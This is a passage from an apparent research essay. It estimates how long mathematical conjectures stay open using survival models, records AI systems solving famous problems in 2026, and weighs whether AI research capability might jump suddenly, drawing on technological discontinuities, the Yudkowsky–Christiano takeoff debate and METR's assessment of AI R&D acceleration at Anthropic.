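2. The conjecture that is open at age 20 then drops out of the count, because nobody knows what will happen to it later.
3. At 40 years, one of the remaining three is solved. The estimate becomes 80% × 2/3, or 53%.
4. At 60 years, one of the remaining two is solved, and the estimate falls to 27%.

A sample of only the three solved conjectures would have put the share still open after 40 years at 33%, instead of 53%.

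Bergal's curve closely fits an exponential model with a half-life of 117 years. Bergal's summary rounds this to about 100 years, which looks the same as Hisano and Sornette's result, but their 100 years is an average wait. In the same units the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.7:

| Estimate | Hazard rate | Half-life | Average wait | Solved within 5 years | Solved within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
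| Hisano and Sornette | 1.00% a year | 69 years | 100 years | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Bergal | 0.59% a year | 117 years | 169 years | 2.9% | 5.8% |

The difference is small compared with the possible biases. Both lists contain famous conjectures, and a conjecture may be famous because it was hard. That would make the estimated waits too long for ordinary conjectures. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated waits too short. The oldest part of the curve is also based on few conjectures.

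### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If an event has occurred S times in T trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). If each year counts as a trial, the rule gives a conjecture that has been open for n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of being solved in the next year. A conjecture posed 8 years ago gets 10%, and one posed 98 years ago gets 1%. The chance of a solution within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1).

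Laplace's rule gives different estimates of how long a conjecture will stay open depending on the unit of time. For a conjecture that has been open for ten years, the chance of a solution in the next ten is 10/21, or 48%, if each year counts as a trial, but 1/3 if each decade does. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this dependence by setting the chance that a problem open for T years stays open for another t years at 1/(1 + t/T), which is 50% in this case. The correction makes little difference for problems more than a century old.

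Under Laplace's rule, an old problem is less likely to be solved soon than a young one, which contradicts the exponential model. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton 2019), a blog post written with Ken Regan, reaches the same conflict by a different argument. If you come across a conjecture at a random moment in its life, there is a 75% chance that the moment is not in the last quarter, in which case the conjecture will stay open for at least another third of its current age. This gives the same probabilities as Sevilla and Erdil's formula. A 300-year-old conjecture would have a 75% chance of lasting another century, compared with only 37% under an exponential model with a constant 1% chance of solution each year.

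Older conjectures can be less likely to be solved in a given year even if no single conjecture's chances change. Suppose half of a group of conjectures are easy, with a hazard rate of 5% a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.2%. The average rate starts at 2.6%. After 50 years mathematicians have solved most of the easy ones, and the average rate among those left is about 0.6%. A mixture seems more realistic than a single rate for every conjecture, but a list of 144 is too short to tell which model fits better.

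The Riemann hypothesis was 163 years old at the end of 2022. The models give these chances of a proof within the next five years:

- Laplace's rule gives 5/169, or about 3.0%.
- A rate of 0.01 a year gives 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9%.
- A half-life of 117 years gives 1 − 2^(−5/117), or about 2.9%.

The proof came in November 2026. One solution with a predicted probability of 3% to 5% is weak evidence against a model, especially when people discuss the problem because it was solved. The Clay Institute's list is a fairer test. Six of its seven problems were open at the end of 2022, and two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, were solved within four years. The chance of two or more solutions in five years was about 3% at a rate of 0.01 per year and about 1% with the longer half-life.

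### Sempere's test on 206 conjectures

In November 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere set up a test of Laplace's rule that nobody could bias by picking solved problems. Sempere, in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, took 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and estimated when people had posed each one. He left out most conjectures about primes, those without a substantial Wikipedia entry, and any he knew someone had already solved. Sempere's code then gives each conjecture its chance under Laplace's rule and simulates the total 10,000 times:

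| Period from November 2022 | Average number solved | 90% interval | 98% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 |
| 5 years | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 |
| 10 years | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 |

The test can distinguish the models. At a constant rate of 0.01 per year, mathematicians would solve about 10 of the 206 conjectures in five years and 20 in ten. Laplace's rule predicts more because many of the conjectures are only a few decades old.

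Sempere planned to count the solutions after three, five and ten years. The first count was due in November 2025, but he does not seem to have published it. Some famous problems of the kind on Wikipedia's list have been resolved since then, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge disproved in July 2026 with a counterexample found using Claude.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the simulation treats each conjecture independently. If one new method or solver can settle many conjectures at once, the total number settled is likely to be far from the average in either direction.

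### More solvers, and stronger ones

Another objection applies to all of these models. A reply in New Scientist in February 2011 argued that Arbesman and Courtland had assumed a constant chance of a solution, even though there were many more mathematicians than before, with better tools. If the hazard rate is 1% a year now but grows by 2% a year, the chance of a solution within 50 years is 58%, compared with 39% at a constant rate.

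A constant rate may have fitted the past because the number of conjectures grew along with the number of mathematicians. Hisano and Sornette found that new conjectures multiplied at about the same pace as the world's population, their proxy for the number of mathematicians, so the effort available for each conjecture could have stayed roughly level.

AI systems can increase that effort without more mathematicians. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given its model. It included full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).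 The average result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

About 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%, have been fully solved. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, mathematicians would have needed six years to solve that many, and at the rate implied by Bergal's half-life, about ten years. The comparison is rough because the 1% rate comes from famous conjectures, and many of the 4,000 problems are obscure.

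The release also included 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. If the same share (18%) of Sempere's 206 conjectures had been resolved, that would be 37, well above his 98% interval for five years. Nobody has checked how much the two lists overlap.

### The solving rate of Erdős problems

The best record of solutions over time is for the Erdős problems on Thomas Bloom's website, which dates from 2023. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts later changes month by month:

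| Period | Problems marked as solved | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 to August 2025 | 111 | 5.6 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 96 | 16 |
| April to September 2026 | 75 | 12.5 |

About 640 problems were unresolved at any time in the last twelve months, so the 171 changes in that period are equivalent to a hazard rate of about 27% a year. Some of these changes record the rediscovery of an old proof rather than new mathematics, and AI tools were at first most useful for finding such proofs. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported four new solutions and nine forgotten ones after going through 700 problems.

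The rate did not climb steadily as AI improved. One likely reason is that the models solved the easy problems first. Bloom writes, in a paper with Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI, that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. The dates are also unreliable, because they show when someone updated the database rather than when the problem was solved. Willems's snapshot of 17 October recorded no solutions for that month, although OpenAI had published many on the 6th.

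A fixed list of hard problems avoids some of these difficulties. In August 2026 Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered hardest and most interesting from 652 open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. At that pace, half of the list would be solved within five to seven months of August, but the pace probably won't continue, because so many of the solutions came at once in OpenAI's release.

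Adamczewski and Bloom also ran GPT-6 Astra on the same conjectures several times, with larger budgets. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in some attempts, but it solved none of the other 56 in a total of 172 attempts. These results look like the mixture of easy and hard problems described above, where "easy" means easy for that model. Waiting longer, or trying again with the same model, would have helped little with most of the 56. A stronger model could change which conjectures are easy, and the hazard rate for a whole list could then jump in a day.

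### What two dates leave out

All of these models use only the date a conjecture was posed and, if it has been solved, the date of the solution, so they cannot show whether partial progress came first. The cap set problem and the sensitivity conjecture would look nearly alike in Bergal's data because both were open for about three decades, but the cap set problem had three weeks of warning and the sensitivity conjecture had 27 years.

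One reader of Lipton's post proposed tracking how ready mathematics was for each problem, on the theory that the chance of a solution jumps when a new tool arrives and then fades. That would require a third date for every conjecture, marking when its warning time began. The seven cases in the previous section with at least four years of warning averaged 18 years.

Using that average as a forecast would repeat Arbesman and Courtland's mistake, because the average leaves out every promising route that has not yet led to a proof. A Kaplan–Meier estimate could include those routes, but someone would have to list and date them before knowing which ones succeed.

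## From conjectures to sudden jumps in AI research capability

To help forecast AI, Bergal estimated how long mathematical conjectures stay open. Bergal suggested that this could provide a starting estimate for how long open theoretical problems in AI will take to solve, to the extent that the two kinds of problem are similar.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used Bergal's figure in a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and for no more money. Davidson deliberately ignored everything about how AI works. The forecast starts with the chance that researchers would succeed in their first year, 1956, and lowers it slightly for each year of failure. Davidson looked for a sensible first-year chance in four sets of comparable cases:

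| Comparable cases | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson found them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | At most 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100 | Weakly |
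| Notable conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The 1/170 yearly chance comes from Bergal's half-life of 117 years. Davidson thought the data on conjectures were better than the data on the other three, but doubted that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. He settled on a first-year chance of about 1/300, which falls to 1/364 after 64 years of failure. This gives a 4.2% chance that AGI arrives between 2021 and 2036, compared with 6.4% if he had started from 1/170. In a comment on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, one reader rejected the method, arguing that nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI was.

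Bergal and Davidson both estimated when success would come, not whether it would come suddenly. Using conjectures to argue for a sudden jump in AI research capability requires more assumptions.

### The premises of the analogy

The argument would go roughly like this:

1. A large improvement in AI research capability depends on someone solving an open problem, such as finding a better way for models to learn.
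2. Open problems in AI are like open conjectures.
3. Conjectures often have abrupt solutions.
4. Once someone solves the AI problem, capability rises sharply within months.

The earlier comparison gives some support to the third premise, because four of its eleven problems were solved almost without warning. However, the sample favours famous surprises, and AI systems helped solve three of the four.

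The second premise is doubtful because a theorem is all or nothing, while capability comes in degrees. The 2005 sieve for prime gaps could get arbitrarily close to the average it needed and still did not prove that bounded gaps exist. An AI system that can do half of a researcher's tasks is already useful. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced the results in one research benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve on it fifteen months later. People could follow that rise and adjust their forecasts as it happened.

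Benchmarks can mislead too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* mentions a November 2026 test of six models on the organisation's own work tasks. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that led its general capability index. But the index measures something close to what people care about, whereas the record of exponents for Fermat's Last Theorem came from a method that could never have proved the theorem.

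Effort is also easier to measure in AI than in mathematics. Nobody knows how many hours mathematicians spent on the sensitivity conjecture, or whether the number rose from decade to decade. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, an annual rate about 90 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023.

A forecast that counts only calendar years doesn't account for this growth. Davidson estimated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when counting calendar years, 8% when counting researcher-years, and 15% when counting increases in computing power. Waiting times based on conjectures would probably overestimate the wait in a field whose effort is growing this quickly.

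### Does AI depend on one missing idea?

The other two premises depend on whether the lack of a single idea can hold AI back for years, with rapid progress once someone finds it. There are at least two possible examples in the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* singles out the Transformer's replacement of an older network design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018, and a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. The essay draws on a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who also tested six smaller changes.

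The reply *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists many techniques in leading Chinese models that Gundlach's team did not test, including ways to activate only a small part of a model for each word and to store less information about earlier text. If these techniques matter as much as the reply suggests, progress comes mostly from accumulating many improvements, and a delay in any one of them would slow it only slightly.

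The Transformer's advantage over the older method grew with the computing power used for training. Researchers measure such an advantage by how many times more computing power the old method would need to match the new one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a factor of about 6 when training uses 10¹⁵ operations and 28 at 10¹⁷. At the scale of the original 2017 models, the extrapolated factor is 91. Part of what looks like a jump therefore came from steadily growing computing budgets.

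*What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a rough guess that better algorithms were multiplying the effective computing power of AI systems by about 4.5 a year on the tasks people care about. At that pace, a 91-fold gain would take three years. Finding a missing idea that produced such a gain at once would matter a great deal to a company, but it would be much less abrupt than the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

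Ideas may still account for most of the progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that improvements in algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. This means that watching computing budgets alone would miss most of the change, though it does not settle whether the improvements were large or small.

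### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts also measured sudden progress in technology, which gives a rival base rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) collected historical data on 38 trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of the tallest building. It defined a discontinuity by how many years early a new record came. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

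The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
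| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military load | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
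| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military load | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump. The jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year and accounted for about 14% of all the progress. Applying that yearly rate to AI research capability would give about a 1% chance of a century-sized jump in the next ten years.

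These figures are loose upper limits for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Much of the data is old and unreliable, and the researchers had to judge which jumps were robust. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to describe earlier progress. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes grew exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was itself accelerating towards a limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several curves for AI progress and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. A new model that looks like a jump from a straight line may therefore look like an ordinary step on an accelerating curve.

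Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes large ones nearly impossible in a fast-moving field. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, a ten-year jump would be 30 doublings, enough to take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of more than 100,000 years. *Over eight months of progress in two* argued that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in 2026, was a large leap, with an estimated horizon of 87 hours against about 12 for its predecessor two months earlier. By AI Impacts' method, eight months of progress in two is a discontinuity of six months. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, could determine only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

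Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition network that helped to start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend. But across the collection, Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. A sudden advance in AI might likewise matter most as the start of faster growth.

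### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, have argued for years about whether AI will change the world gradually. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains his reasoning. If someone can build an impressive machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and a slightly worse version of a transformative machine would still have a large effect. He still put the chance of a faster change at about one in three.

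Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in a written chat in September 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors, but argued that they often have little effect. He pointed out that there was an almost-critical nuclear pile only an hour before the first critical one. He also thought that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in Go despite containing few new techniques. His other main example was chimpanzees, which have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

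Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, whereas AI companies work directly on making their systems useful and would quickly find any simple change that made a product ten times better. He also expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it.

Both positions are compatible with smooth underlying progress. They differ on whether visible effects, such as economic output, will rise along with it. On that question, the history of conjectures favours Yudkowsky. The sieve of 2005 was almost enough to prove bounded gaps, but it did not yield a weaker version of the theorem that anyone could use instead. Companies can sell an AI system that is almost good enough, however, so people will see its effects earlier.

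Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on and found only the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and the chance that it would solve the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance. Christiano said that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of a sudden AI takeoff from 30% to 50%, or by somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

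In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access, according to the company's description quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. No system solved the hardest problem, the sixth, so the year's results were consistent with Christiano's 4% forecast.

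Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the observer should have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1. Christiano also warned that the bet was a weak test of the larger dispute, since he had never worked on theorem proving, few people had invested in it, and he had almost no trend to extrapolate.

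### AI's mathematical record

By the summer of 2025, AI performance on olympiad problems was trending upward, though a single contest was limited evidence. Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* described the baseline as high, since the best general-purpose models could already solve two of six problems on a similar American contest.

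The gold medal looks even less abrupt when the problems' difficulty is considered. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems on a numerical scale. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that the models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. A Google model had solved a 30 that May, and AlphaProof had solved a 40 a year earlier. The new models were more reliable, making no mistakes in the five proofs with only one attempt at each problem. But the same models might have missed gold in a typical year, which has two medium problems and two hard ones.

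Research problems soon replaced the contests as a test:

| Date | Result |
| --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Four of six olympiad problems |
| July 2025 | Five of six olympiad problems |
| February 2026 | About half of the ten questions in First Proof |
| May 2026 | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture |
| August 2026 | Two of 68 hard Erdős problems at the first attempt |
| October 2026 | Results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems |
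| November 2026 | Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP |

First Proof was a set of research questions that a group of mathematicians had answered but not published, so that no model could have seen the answers. Google DeepMind reported that most of the experts it consulted judged six of its system's ten answers correct.

No single measure covers the whole table. By the end of 2025, Olympiad problems were nearly useless as a test, and nobody knew how to convert a score on them into a probability of settling an eighty-year-old conjecture. In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks was one of the three measures that had sped up. The improvement coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An observer could therefore have known that AI mathematics was improving quickly, and faster than before, without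 knowing which famous problems were within reach.

Even a well-informed mathematician could badly underestimate the trend. In March 2025, Daniel Litt bet at 3 to 1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Less than a year later, he expected to lose. He changed his mind before the unit distance result, so the earlier progress had been enough to make him revise a five-year forecast. But it did not help anyone predict which problem would fall next, and Bloom had not expected unit distances to fall so soon.

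### How steady growth produces sudden solutions

Steady improvement in ability can make a particular problem fall suddenly. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right. That chance rises by ten percentage points a year. The model makes 100 attempts a year, and a proof checker detects any correct proof.

| Year | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finding a 20-step proof that year | Chance of finding a 40-step proof that year |
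| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.01% | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.4% | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 70% | 8% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 80% | 69% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 90% | Almost 100% | 77% |

In year 2, a single attempt at the 20-step proof succeeds with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 8%. A year later the figures are 1.2% and 69%. The failed attempts alone would give little sign that the problem was about to be solved, but someone who knew the model's reliability and the length of the proof could have predicted the year fairly well.

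More attempts have a similar effect. With 10,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the model would be almost certain to find the 20-step proof in year 2. A company can therefore solve a problem sooner by suddenly spending more on it, even without a better model.

If a long list of problems needed widely varying numbers of steps, the number solved would rise gradually. But if many of them needed between 20 and 25 steps, those would be solved at about the same time. This may partly explain why so many old problems were solved in the second half of 2026, although companies also chose when to publish.

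The example leaves out problems that need an idea the model cannot come up with, where its chance of success stays near zero however many times it tries. A forecaster also rarely knows how long the shortest proof is. For example, nobody knew in April 2016 that the cap set problem had a proof a few pages long.

Several of the jumps that AI Impacts found happened because a steadily improving technology could not do a task at all until it passed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic until it could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly that of a fast liner, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time planes could cross, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as liners, and the record jumped. Missiles are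 a clearer case, because a ballistic missile has to travel at several thousand miles an hour to reach another continent at all. Grace argues that someone who followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the jump of 1957.

AI research has similar thresholds. A system that completes only 8% of week-long research projects on its own can't replace much of a team's work, but one that completes 69% can. Researchers can still use the weaker system for single steps and correct its mistakes, so the value of AI to a laboratory should rise more smoothly than its success rate on whole projects.

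### The pace of AI research

METR looked for signs of such a change at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

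*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives some reasons for caution. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

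Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. If both double, progress is twice as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and computing power 1.37. Companies have good reason to buy more computing power when their researchers become more productive, and Tadepalli calculates that, after allowing for this, AI is directly responsible for less than half of the speed-up. This changes the explanation for the speed-up more than the forecast, since companies can keep buying computing power as long as they can afford it.

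A year at twice the old speed puts Anthropic one year ahead of its earlier trend, which is not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. The larger worry is that the acceleration will compound. If some amount of progress takes 12 months, and each such amount halves the time needed for the next, the following ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into two years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But a one-off boost from AI would also produce a single doubling, and METR's data are not yet enough to tell which happened.

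Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for faster progress, based on what it expected from future models.

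Anthropic and OpenAI have also published pretraining loss, a measure that could give earlier notice. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it has fallen over time at both companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits for this loss and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. Research ability could therefore jump while loss improved at the expected rate.

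Other measures are nearing their upper limits. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Outsiders see even less than evaluators do. METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If capability did jump, the public might learn of it months after the company, much as number theorists learned of Wiles's proof in 1993, two years after he had reduced it to a single calculation.
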